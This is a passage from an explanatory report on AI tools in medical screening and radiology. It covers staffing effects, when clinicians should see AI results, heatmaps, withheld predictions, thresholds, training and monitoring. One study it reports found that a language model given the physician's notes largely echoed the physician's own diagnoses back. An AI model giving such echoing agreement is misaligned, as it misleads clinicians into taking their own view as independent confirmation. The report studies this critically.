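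A general radiology department with fast-growing demand would soon need more reading time than before, but a screening unit with slow growth could do the same work with far fewer people for decades, unless it was short-staffed to begin with.

Growth of 8% a year is plausible for Britain, where complex scans rose by 9% in the latest year, but not for the United States over the long term. Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction* reports a projection that American imaging will grow by 16.9% to 26.9% by 2055 if current trends do not continue. Even the higher figure is less than 1% a year, so growth would take more than 14 years to cancel out a saving of 13%. But American hospitals rarely have a second reader, so they could not save this much just by replacing one.

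Hinton's explanation that cheaper reading leads to more scans also fits screening less well than the rest of radiology. A doctor can order more CT scans when they become cheaper or faster. The English breast programme invites women every three years from the age of 50 until they turn 71, and cheaper reading does not change that schedule. The government would have to invite more women or invite them more often.

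British consultants spend only 48% of their time reporting scans, so cutting reporting time by 13% frees about 6% of their working hours. In a department of 20 radiologists, that is the work of 1.3 people. About four of the 20 will probably retire within five years, so the hospital could cut a post by not replacing one of them.

Britain's shortage of consultants is also larger than the saving AI might bring. If the country needs about 7,200 consultants and AI reduced that number by 13%, it would still need about 6,250. It has about 4,900, including temporary staff.

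### What could turn saved time into lost posts

A shortage protects jobs only if hospitals have the money to hire. In 2025, 38% of British radiology departments had a recruitment freeze, double the share a year earlier, even as the shortage grew. A hospital with a freeze may treat time saved by AI as a reason to leave a post empty.

British hospitals could use the time AI saves to bring work back to their own staff before cutting jobs. In 2025 they spent £362 million, enough to pay for about 3,000 full-time consultants, on outside companies, overtime and temporary staff to report scans that their own radiologists had no time for.

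But outside companies could also speed up job losses. About 650 British consultants now do most of their work for companies that report scans remotely, more than double the number five years ago. These companies sell finished reports, so one that used AI to produce them with fewer radiologists could charge less. A hospital might then send out more scans and employ fewer radiologists itself, without directly replacing anyone with AI.

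Job losses also depend on how hospitals and practices are paid. A practice paid per scan can earn more by having the same staff read more scans. A hospital with a fixed budget earns nothing from extra scans, so it has more reason to save on salaries. If insurers paid less for AI-assisted readings, practices would have to get each radiologist to read more scans.

Radiologists have less legal protection than some of them think. The AI Act's oversight rules do not forbid replacing a radiologist with AI, although Ángel Morales of the Spanish Society of Medical Radiology told Xataka that European rules do. If a country let AI clear low-risk mammograms, radiologists could lose both readings of those scans, a larger loss of work than in the table above.

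Hospitals could also give the work to less specialised staff. Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, told Eadicicco that he worries about hospitals using AI to justify replacing a specialist radiologist with a primary care doctor. Radiologists might then lose work even if the number of clinicians stayed the same.

### Three scenarios for 2035

In *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026) tried to make the disagreement about the future more precise. Each independently wrote a job description for a radiologist in 2035, and they then compared the results.

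| Scenario | Routine scans | Number of radiologists | Their jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion (Korchi) | AI assists the radiologist | Grows with demand | More complex cases and more contact with patients |
| Concentration (Beger) | AI drafts reports and radiologists approve them | Falls | Better but harder jobs for fewer people |
| Stratification (Agten) | AI reads alone and people audit it | Falls, perhaps only slightly | A few highly paid experts, a group who perform procedures, and many remote auditors |

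In Agten's scenario, the auditors check AI results at high speed for little more than a trainee's pay. They might have so little time per case that the tool would in effect make the decisions. Job counts would not show this kind of displacement, because the auditors would still be employed.

Beger argues that departments will need fewer radiologists if each one produces more. That holds only if output per radiologist grows faster than demand. If the number of complex scans in Britain keeps growing by 5.9% a year, it will be 77% higher after ten years, and each radiologist would have to read over 77% more before staff numbers could fall. In the example above, AI lets each radiologist read about 15% more. Korchi's scenario has the opposite weakness, because it depends on demand continuing to grow quickly and on someone paying for the extra scans.

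Beger, Korchi and Agten agree that AI will not eliminate radiologists, but their agreement is weak evidence because the exercise asked each of them to describe a radiologist's job. Beger works for GE HealthCare, which sells imaging AI, and Korchi owns shares in several companies in the field. Agten, who wrote the most pessimistic description, declares no conflicts of interest. Their paper gives no probabilities, so it is more useful for working out what each outcome would require than for predicting which one will happen.

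### Film readers, retinal graders and trainees

The people most exposed to AI may be missing from these figures. Some mammogram readers in England are specially trained radiographers rather than doctors, and most people who grade retinal photographs are not doctors either. The Royal College of Radiologists' census counts only doctors, so it would not show whether programmes were cutting these jobs.

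Retinal graders are especially exposed to job losses because grading is most of their job. If they looked only at the photographs flagged by the program that Dvey-Aharon and colleagues tested, their work would fall by about 81%, and the number of people screened would have to grow fivefold to make up for it. At 8% growth a year, that would take 21 years.

AI could mean either less or more work for radiographers who read mammograms. If a programme replaces one of two readers, it must choose whether to keep the radiologist or the radiographer, who usually costs less. In Vogel's *What the increasing presence of AI means for radiographers*, a British radiographer who reports on images himself expects that some tasks may move from radiologists to radiographers, though this is one person's opinion rather than employment data.

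Doctors still want to become radiologists. British training posts had about 11 applicants each in 2025, up from 4 in 2013. But AI could harm trainees by taking over the simple cases they learn on. Jones suspects this may close off entry to the profession, but gives no data.

Something similar may already be happening because of outsourcing. When British hospitals send scans to outside companies, they often send the simpler ones, and 55% of the doctors who lead radiology departments are concerned that this leaves trainees with fewer opportunities to learn. AI could have the same effect on a larger scale. Beger and colleagues call it "never-skilling" when trainees never learn the basics. If AI slowed training, Britain could end up with fewer radiologists even though hospitals still had jobs for them.

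## What the clinician sees, and in what order

Clinicians will go on reading most screening images for some years, so the way a tool presents its results to them matters a great deal. A tool supports clinicians if it adds information they can check and leaves the decision to them. A box around a spot on a mammogram can do both, because the radiologist can examine the spot and dismiss it. But a general practitioner cannot check a retinal grade, and clinicians no longer make the decision on images tagged "normal" once they stop opening them.

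Limiting AI to a supporting role does not by itself prevent errors. The Nottingham readers could see every image and disagree with the program, yet they missed more of the cancers it had not marked, and their eyes rested on slightly fewer spots per second. Designers can choose when the result appears, what appears with it, whether the tool sometimes withholds it, and how suspicious a finding must be before the tool flags it. A choice that reduces one kind of error often increases another.

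### Before, during or after the first reading

A radiologist can see the AI's results while reading or only afterwards. In a third arrangement, the radiologist only checks what the AI has found. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, describes this arrangement as not yet licensed for clinical work. In experiments, "AI first" usually means only that clinicians see the tool's answer before they give their own, so it overlaps with showing the results during the reading.

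The argument for an independent first reading concerns the cases that both the tool and the clinician miss:

share missed by both = share the tool misses × share of those that the clinician also misses

Suppose a tool misses 20% of cancers, and a radiologist reading alone would miss 30% of those. Together they miss 6% of all cancers. If she searches less because the tool has marked nothing, and misses 60% of those cancers instead, the combined figure rises to 12%. Reading first without the tool prevents this loss, provided she keeps to her finding when the tool doesn't mark it. Reading first cannot help with cancers that are hard for both to see.

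In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders directly. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight had to record a provisional answer for every finding before seeing the AI's results, and could then revise it.

| | AI shown with the image | AI shown after a provisional answer |
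|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Correct answers overall | 91% | 90% |
| Images for which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output were misled less when it was wrong but benefited less when it was right. At these rates, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than a third of cases, far more often than a screening tool is. That threshold is rough because the differences are small and only 19 people took part. The order also made no clear difference to how many findings the radiologists missed.

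A study from Milan found even less difference between the orders. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Filippo Pesapane and colleagues gave six breast radiologists 200 mammograms with an AI's suggested category for each. The researchers had moved 30% of the suggestions up or down by one category. When the radiologists saw a wrong suggestion before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they saw it after their own reading, they gave up a correct answer for it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Some of those who saw it first would probably have chosen the wrong category anyway, so showing the suggestion first may have done no more harm than showing it afterwards.

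The veterinary radiologists seldom changed their answers, while the radiologists in Milan often did. This may be partly because moving an answer by a single category is a small change.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order matters, using a language model and written cases. Seventy American physicians scored 85% when they saw the model's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI, they scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the model's analysis first did about 9 points better (95% confidence interval 1 to 16).

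The model also gave less independent advice when the physician answered first. The system had asked it for its own analysis, but its input included what the physician had written. In a sample of 29 such cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model had gone first. A physician who took this agreement as confirmation would mostly be getting her own opinion back. A mammography program avoids the problem because it analyses only the images. A language model could avoid it by answering before it receives the physician's notes.

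The experimental evidence for an independent first reading is therefore weaker than the argument for it suggests. None of the three experiments took place in a screening programme, where the tool is nearly always right and a clinician may be more tempted to stop searching.

### What an independent reading costs in time

A clinician who sees the AI's results only after reading an image has to go back to it. In *Deep learning system improved detection efficacy of fetal intracranial malformations*, a randomised trial of ultrasound, the median time per image was 6 seconds without AI, 7 seconds when clinicians saw the AI's results during the reading, and 11 seconds when they saw them afterwards.

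For lung nodules on CT scans, the effect on reading time is much less certain. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, combined earlier studies and estimated that using AI after the reading added 78 seconds per case, while using it during the reading saved 11. Neither estimate is reliable, because the confidence intervals ran from 58 seconds saved to 213 added for AI after the reading, and from 499 saved to 476 added for AI during it. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, an earlier review, found two studies that compared the orders. Sensitivity was about 2 percentage points higher with AI after the reading, but the reviewers considered AI during the reading more practical because it saves time.

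Reading a scan independently takes longer than reading it with another reader's findings in view, even when that other reader is a person. In the UK's lung screening trial, four radiologists' average times ranged from 7.0 to 12.4 minutes per case when they read independently, and from 6.2 to 8.6 minutes when they could see a trained radiographer's findings, according to *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*.

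The veterinary radiologists are an exception, since they averaged about 190 seconds per image in either order. Those who answered first often spent little time on the AI's results, so they may have avoided taking longer by ignoring most of the advice.

A tool can save most of this time by alerting the clinician only when its result differs from theirs. The "safety net" in the German breast programme works this way, and its alert appeared in fewer than 1 in 100 examinations. If each alert took a minute to check, this would add about half a second per examination on average. But a radiologist who gets no alert learns that the software did not rate the examination as highly suspicious, which may make her too confident that it is normal.

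In double reading, a programme can instead keep the two readings independent and have a third person settle disagreements. *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading* (Brancato, Magni and colleagues, 2025) simulated the use of AI as an independent second reader and found that it raised sensitivity without lowering specificity. The EDITH trial will test both this arrangement and AI-first sorting in routine screening.

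### Heatmaps that persuade

An explanation should help a clinician judge whether an output is right. For images, the usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the areas that contributed most to the output.

The Milan radiologists read the mammograms in three rounds at least a month apart, first alone, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps. The heatmaps roughly halved how often wrong suggestions misled the radiologists, and the least experienced gained the most. Radiologists who saw the AI's suggestion first followed a wrong suggestion in 17.8% of cases with heatmaps, compared with 36.1% without them. Those who saw it afterwards abandoned a correct answer in 17.2% of cases, compared with 33.9%. On the mammograms with unaltered suggestions, accuracy was 90.1% with AI and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% when the radiologists read alone.

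This result has several weaknesses. The heatmaps always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same mammograms for the third time and had more experience with the AI. The benefit also appears smaller in the study's statistical model than in the raw counts. For suggestions shown first, the model's odds ratio of 0.56 would lower a rate of 36% to about 24%, not 18%. The study had only six readers, and half of the mammograms showed cancer.

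How the researchers created the errors also matters. If they changed only the category and left the program's heatmap unchanged, the two would sometimes have contradicted each other. A radiologist who saw a high-risk category beside a heatmap that highlighted little would have had a clue that something was wrong. This clue may be missing when the program itself makes a mistake, because the category and the heatmap then come from the same faulty analysis.

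AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an older, less encouraging experiment. A University of Michigan team led by Sarah Jabbour asked clinicians in 13 states to judge the causes of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some clinicians saw predictions from an AI that the researchers had made systematically biased.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
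| Standard AI | 75.9% |
| Standard AI with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% |
| Biased AI with explanations | 63.9% |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased AI, a gain that could be due to chance. Two thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be biased in this way. The clinicians were also hospital generalists, whereas the Milan readers were breast specialists, who are better able to judge whether a coloured area is suspicious.

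Pesapane warns in AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows where the program found something but not why. He thinks a heatmap should prompt radiologists to look again and never reassure them.

A heatmap is persuasive when it marks areas an expert would find plausible, so it can look convincing without any connection to how the program works. In the mammography experiment described in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by marking the most likely areas of disease.

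An explanation helps a clinician judge an output only if it tends to look different when the output is wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, 22% of the tool's flags are correct. Suppose 90% of the correct flags come with a convincing heatmap. If 80% of the false flags do too, a flag with a convincing heatmap has only a 24% chance of being correct. If 30% of the false flags do, the chance is 46%. A clinician may feel equally reassured in both cases, because she sees one heatmap at a time and cannot compare these rates.

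Written explanations can also draw attention away from the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 members of the public to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Participants could open the documents behind each verdict and rated these documents the most useful source, but they consulted them less often when the AI also gave a written explanation. Those who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations. The experiment did not involve clinicians, but a doctor who has read a fluent paragraph about a scan might likewise feel less need to examine the scan. A button that opens the marked area at full size may therefore help more than a paragraph about it.

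### When the tool says nothing

In selective prediction, the tool withholds its output on cases where it is likely to be wrong. This should prevent overreliance, as long as clinicians then decide as they would have without the tool. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

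The researchers used 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure, in which a patient cannot breathe well enough. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient may have more than one at once. For each patient, an AI scored each cause from 0 to 100. The clinicians estimated how likely each cause was and chose treatments.

Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI had made at least one harmful prediction in three of those six. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. For the other 134, they replaced all the wrong predictions, and a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm that the message did not mean the patient was free of the condition.

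The table covers only the conditions on which the AI's prediction was potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positives (treating a condition the patient does not have) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negatives (not treating a condition the patient has) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions had lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 points, and withholding the predictions recovered 5 of those points by reducing unnecessary treatment. Clinicians no longer saw a false "likely", and their false positives returned to the level without AI. They no longer saw a false "unlikely" either, so false negatives should also have returned to their level without AI, 31%, but they stayed at 42%.

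Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the check beforehand. The predictions that remained visible may also have drawn their attention to other causes. For example, if the tool rated heart failure as likely and deferred on pneumonia, a doctor might treat only the heart failure.

The partial recovery is less certain than the rise in false negatives. The researchers compared each AI group only with the results without AI, so they did not test whether 55% was really better than 50%. They also estimated accuracy and the two error rates in separate statistical models. Error rates of 41% and 42% would imply an accuracy of 58% or 59% rather than 55%, so the recovery may have been larger than it appears.

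False negatives rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used decision-support software in practice, but by 2 points among the 78 who had. Experience with the software may help clinicians understand what a withheld result means. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers had not designed the study to compare these groups.

The researchers used the known diagnoses to identify the wrong predictions, so a real tool could not withhold them as accurately. It would have to withhold its lowest-confidence outputs, and clinicians would still see its high-confidence mistakes. They might also undertreat patients whose correct results were withheld.

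Screening differs because the clinician usually has one question to answer, whether to send someone for further tests. Jabbour and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in wildlife conservation, where people had a single answer to give and withholding the AI's output did reduce the harm from its errors. But mammography software that marks one area and withholds its output on another could create the same problem as in the hospital cases. Since nearly everyone in screening is healthy, a reader could easily take a missing mark to mean that nothing is there. A screening programme could instead send every case with withheld output to two readers, so that withholding leads to more scrutiny.

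### Where to set the threshold

Most tools calculate a score and flag every case above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false flags. The following illustrative table is for a tool that screens 10,000 people, 70 of whom have the disease. The first two columns of figures are assumptions, as is the one minute it takes to check each flag.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases missed | Healthy people flagged | Flags that are correct | Time spent checking |
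|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 99% | 21 | 99 | 33% | 2.5 hours |
| Medium | 80% | 98% | 14 | 199 | 22% | 4.3 hours |
| Low | 90% | 93% | 7 | 695 | 8% | 12.6 hours |

Each step down, from high to medium and from medium to low, finds 7 more cases. The first step adds about 14 false flags per extra case, and the second adds about 71. A programme might accept both steps if missing the disease is very harmful.

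Readers did worse on cancers that the program had missed, so Taib and colleagues recommend accounting for this effect when setting thresholds. With a lower threshold, the program misses fewer cancers. But if only 8% of its flags are correct, clinicians may start to dismiss them too quickly, and underreliance on flags could replace overreliance on their absence.

The threshold also affects clinicians' decisions directly. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, a red triangle marked every finding that the AI scored at 60% or more. Radiologists who saw the AI's results with the image reported 20% of the findings scored from 55% to 59%, and 48% of those scored from 60% to 65%. Among radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's results, the figures were 25% and 40%. This second group hardly revised their answers afterwards, so their 15-point increase must mostly reflect real differences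 between the findings. The first group's increase was 13 points larger, and that difference is a better estimate of the triangle's effect than their full 28-point increase.

Showing the score instead of a flag avoids this sharp boundary, but a displayed probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of people given a 20% chance of disease have it. As Pesapane points out, a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. The veterinary AI flagged only findings that scored at least 60%, but just 52% of its flags matched the majority opinion of expert radiologists. The researchers had warned participants that the scores might not be true probabilities.

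The number must also fit the people being screened. Suppose developers calibrated a program on images of which half showed cancer, and it displays "80%". That score corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. In screening, where 0.7% of people have the disease, the odds must be adjusted:

odds in screening = displayed odds × (odds of disease in screening ÷ odds of disease in the calibration images) = 4 × (0.007 ÷ 1) ≈ 0.028

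The true chance is then about 2.7%, assuming the disease looks the same in both groups. A radiologist who believed the display would be overconfident by 77 percentage points.

A clinician can misinterpret even a well-calibrated probability if she does not know what information the software used. If the software has already taken a woman's age into account and the radiologist then raises the estimate because of it, the radiologist counts the same evidence twice. The radiologist also needs to know the probability at which the screening programme recommends recall, since 3% may be low for an individual but high for a screening test.

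### Asking for an answer or a reason first

A system can require clinicians to enter an answer before it shows them the tool's, rather than trusting them to form one first. This can go wrong if they then seldom revise their answers. In the veterinary experiment, the eight radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and changed their minds in about 5% of their disagreements with the AI.

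They probably should have done so more often. Each question had a yes-or-no answer, so whenever the radiologists and the AI disagreed, one side was right. Their final answers differed on 11% of findings, and the AI was about 4 percentage points more accurate overall. The AI must therefore have been right and the radiologists wrong on about 7.5% of findings, and the reverse on about 3.5%, so the AI was right in roughly two thirds of the remaining disagreements. Committing to an answer had apparently replaced some overreliance with underreliance. These radiologists also liked the AI less, rating its help with speed at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group.

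The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues were more willing to reconsider. After they answered, the system showed where their analysis and the AI's agreed and differed, and gave the arguments for and against each diagnosis. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Clinicians may be more likely to reconsider when they see a comparison with their own reasoning than when they see a list of flags, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

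Senior and junior clinicians may need different prompts. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a program called AICare with 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians. AICare charts how a patient's risk has changed, lists the factors behind its prediction and lets clinicians open the underlying measurements. Experts opened more of the data than juniors did, to challenge the program's reasoning, and took slightly longer. Juniors used the program mainly to structure their analysis.

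Access to the evidence was therefore not enough to make juniors check it. The clinicians' confidence rose with AICare while their accuracy stayed about the same, which is a warning sign of overconfidence. Juniors might benefit more from having to write down their own assessment first, but this experiment tested only AICare's displays.

A first answer also lets a hospital measure the tool's influence. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compares the share of wrong first diagnoses that physicians correct after seeing the AI's answer with the share of correct ones that they abandon. Subtracting the second share from the first can be misleading, though. If a physician's first diagnosis is right in 90 of 100 cases, and she then corrects 30% of her errors and abandons 5% of her correct answers, the difference is 25 points in the AI's favour,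 even though she has gained 3 correct answers and lost 4.5.

Some designs also have clinicians give reasons. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that when the AI's confidence in a critical finding is very high, radiologists who disagree could explain why in writing or ask a second radiologist. This would make them think before rejecting a strong warning. But if only disagreement requires a reason, a busy clinician may agree to save time. Having every clinician write a short description of the image before seeing the AI's result would avoid this, because they would have to write it whether or not they later agreed. It could also help a radiologist in court, since mock jurors were more lenient towards one who had first read the scan without AI.

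Pesapane recommends that clinicians first read each case without AI and write down their answer, but the radiologists in his study still abandoned a correct answer in a third of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. A written record can show that a clinician changed her answer, but it does not stop her from changing it. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from small experiments outside routine screening.

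| Measure | Failure it addresses | Failure it may worsen | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician answers before seeing the tool's result | Overreliance | Underreliance, longer reading | Weak: small experiments with conflicting results |
| Tool appears only when it disagrees with a clear reading | Disease the clinician has missed | Overconfidence when no alert appears | Moderate for finding cancers: routine use in Germany, but no separate test of the alert |
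| Tool gives a separate opinion in double reading | Errors copied from one reader to the other | Loss of a human reading | Moderate: simulations and studies of past images |
| Heatmaps | Overreliance | Overconfidence in a wrong output | Weak: one positive study with six readers, one larger study without a clear benefit |
| Easy access to the underlying evidence | Overreliance, displacement of judgement | Longer reading | Weak: members of the public and 16 clinicians |
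| Withholding doubtful outputs | Overreliance, especially false positives | False negatives | Moderate: 259 clinicians, but no screening cases and an unrealistically good choice of outputs to withhold |
| Lower flagging threshold | Disease missed because the tool did not flag it | False positives, underreliance on flags | Strong for the trade-off itself, weak for how readers respond |
| Calibrated probability instead of a flag | Overconfidence, overreliance on borderline flags | Undue trust in a precise number | Weak: mainly an argument from statistics |
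| Written reasons for disagreeing | Underreliance | Overreliance, if agreeing needs no reason | Very weak: a proposal |

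## Training, staffing and monitoring

A screening programme trains radiologists and can set workloads that leave them enough time to examine each image. It can also look up what happened to patients two years later, so that radiologists learn whether they were right. An AI tool's interface can show the tool's result at a sensible moment, but it cannot provide that time or follow-up.

### Twenty hours of teaching about AI

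Warning clinicians about overreliance is the obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to a randomly chosen half of the physicians. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

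In the preprint, physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the others, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The graders did not know which group a physician was in. The registered protocol, *Trust or Verify*, lists 50 participants, but the results cover only 44, which is a small reason for caution in a trial of this size.

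The course clearly did not make these physicians immune to bad advice. But it may still have helped them, because everyone in the trial had taken it. To measure the effect of training, researchers would also need physicians without it:

effect of training = loss among untrained physicians − loss among trained physicians

The trial measured only the loss among trained physicians, which was 14 points. The course prevented almost half of the harm if untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, but none if they would also have lost 14. A screening programme could compare trained and untrained readers by training a random half of its readers a few months before the rest and testing everyone in between.

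An earlier trial from the same group has the same gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that physicians with access to a language model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. The paper presents this as support for AI education, but both groups had received the education, so the difference shows only the value of access. The 2024 trial in which GPT-4 barely helped American physicians, who had no such course, is a poor comparison because they scored 74% without the model and had much less room to improve.

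In a third trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The colour was based on ratings by three other language models, so it gave these physicians a hint about which recommendations were wrong, and a reminder to be careful without such a hint might have achieved much less.

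In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) tried a shorter form of teaching with 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students whose first rankings were less accurate improved the most, though they also had the most room to improve.

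Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than students who did neither. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not seem to tell helpful influence from harmful influence. This conclusion goes slightly beyond what the ratings support, because a student who knows she changed her answer can correctly report being influenced without knowing whether the change was an improvement. All the students had attended the lecture, so the exercise also cannot show what effect the lecture had.

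None of these studies involved screening images. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues set out the European endoscopy society's position, including that doctors should be trained not to rely exclusively on AI. They could not grade the evidence because there were no prospective studies, so their six recommendations rest on expert opinion. They also say there is no established way to eliminate automation bias. They want doctors to be competent in ordinary endoscopy before they use AI, but do not recommend when trainees should start using it.

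The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) recommends that suppliers tell staff which errors a program tends to make, such as missing lung nodules next to the mediastinum, the space between the lungs. Ideally, it adds, staff should also practise overriding wrong results on images that do not affect patients. This seems more useful than a general warning because it helps radiologists know where to look for errors, but it needs testing.

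### Recording what the tool changes

A programme can measure a tool's influence if it records the clinician's first judgement, the tool's output and the final decision for each case, and later adds the patient's outcome.

| First judgement | Tool | Final decision | Outcome | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Flag | Recall | Cancer | Correction gained |
| Recall | Clear | Clear | No cancer | Correction gained |
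| Recall | Clear | Clear | Cancer | Correct judgement abandoned |
| Clear | Flag | Recall | No cancer | Correct judgement abandoned |
| Clear | Flag | Clear | Either | Override |
| Recall | Clear | Recall | Either | Override |

Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 cases and her first judgement differs from the tool's in 100. She switches to the tool's answer in 42 of these and overrides it in 58. If 30 of the switches are right and 12 are wrong, she gains a net 18 correct decisions. A colleague with the same number of switches and overrides might make 12 right switches and 30 wrong ones, for a net loss of 18. Both have an override rate of 5.8% of all cases.

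Sánchez proposes studying override rates but warns against using them alone. A rate near zero can come from careless approval, but also from an accurate tool or easy cases. A high rate may mean that staff are tired of alerts and dismiss them without looking. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends a better approach, which is to track both how often people and AI disagree and what the disagreements lead to.

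Even the net gain can mislead, because it counts every decision equally. Suppose the 30 good switches avoided 29 needless recalls and found 1 cancer, while the 12 bad ones caused 10 needless recalls and missed 2 cancers. The programme would have made 18 more correct decisions but found one fewer cancer. The programme should therefore report cancers and recalls separately.

The record must contain the decision about the patient's management as well as the category the clinician gave the image. In the Ankara experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, trainees sometimes chose the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong AI estimate. In 19.4% of these cases, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A record of categories alone would have shown these cases as successes.

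Comparing staff by experience also helps. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI advice reduced accuracy more than twice as much among students as among qualified radiographers. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* describes young pathologists as the most vulnerable and recommends following them up and making confidence ratings part of the decision. Those ratings could go in the same record.

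It takes time for clinicians to enter a first judgement before they see the tool's output. A programme could ask for this in one session out of ten, chosen at random. The sample would be smaller, and clinicians might behave differently in those sessions, but the programme would keep most of the time saved by the tool.

### Waiting for missed disease

A programme discovers missed cancers only as interval cancers or at the next screening, so it can fill in the outcomes in the table above much sooner for recalls than for clear results.

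*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) lists this problem, partial verification, among those that developers of thyroid AI must address. It makes early reports on a screening tool look too favourable. The programme soon records a success when the tool's output leads a radiologist to recall a woman with cancer, but if the output leads the radiologist to drop a correct suspicion, the file shows only a clear result that matches the tool's.

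The Royal College would ideally compare AI results with laboratory findings or the patient's final outcome, but it accepts the radiologist's report as a substitute. The report is a weak check for missed disease if the radiologist saw the AI's result first, because when the tool misses a cancer and she accepts its result, the audit will score the tool as correct.

A programme can get an earlier warning by having a second radiologist, who has not seen the tool's output, read every case in which a colleague first favoured recall and then decided against it. These cases are few, and they are where the tool is most likely to have led a radiologist to abandon a correct judgement. The second radiologist would still miss some cancers, so the programme also has to link its records to later diagnoses.

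### Unaided practice and planted cases

If using AI might erode doctors' skill, a programme can schedule regular work without it, but some patients would then lose the benefit of AI. In the American colonoscopy rollout, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about 5 percentage points. If a clinic switched it off on one day in 20, 50 of every 1,000 patients would have an unaided examination, and doctors would find adenomas in two or three fewer of them. That is a small loss if unaided work preserves a skill that doctors need, but nobody has shown that it does.

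Mammogram readers can practise on old images at no risk to patients. British breast screening readers already take regular tests of this kind through the PERFORMS scheme. Such tests are imprecise for individuals. If a reader finds 80% of the cancers in a set that contains 30, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so only a large decline in performance would stand out. Pooling results from 20 readers would reduce the margin to about 3 points. Sánchez regards regular unaided audits as "a research question and not a ready standard", because nobody knows how often to hold them or how large a decline they could detect.

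Readers also know when they are taking a test and may search harder than they do in routine work. Planted cases avoid this problem. The programme adds an old image with a known cancer to the normal worklist under an invented name, along with a tool output that wrongly clears it. If the radiologist also clears it, the system notifies her afterwards. Airport security services similarly use software to insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

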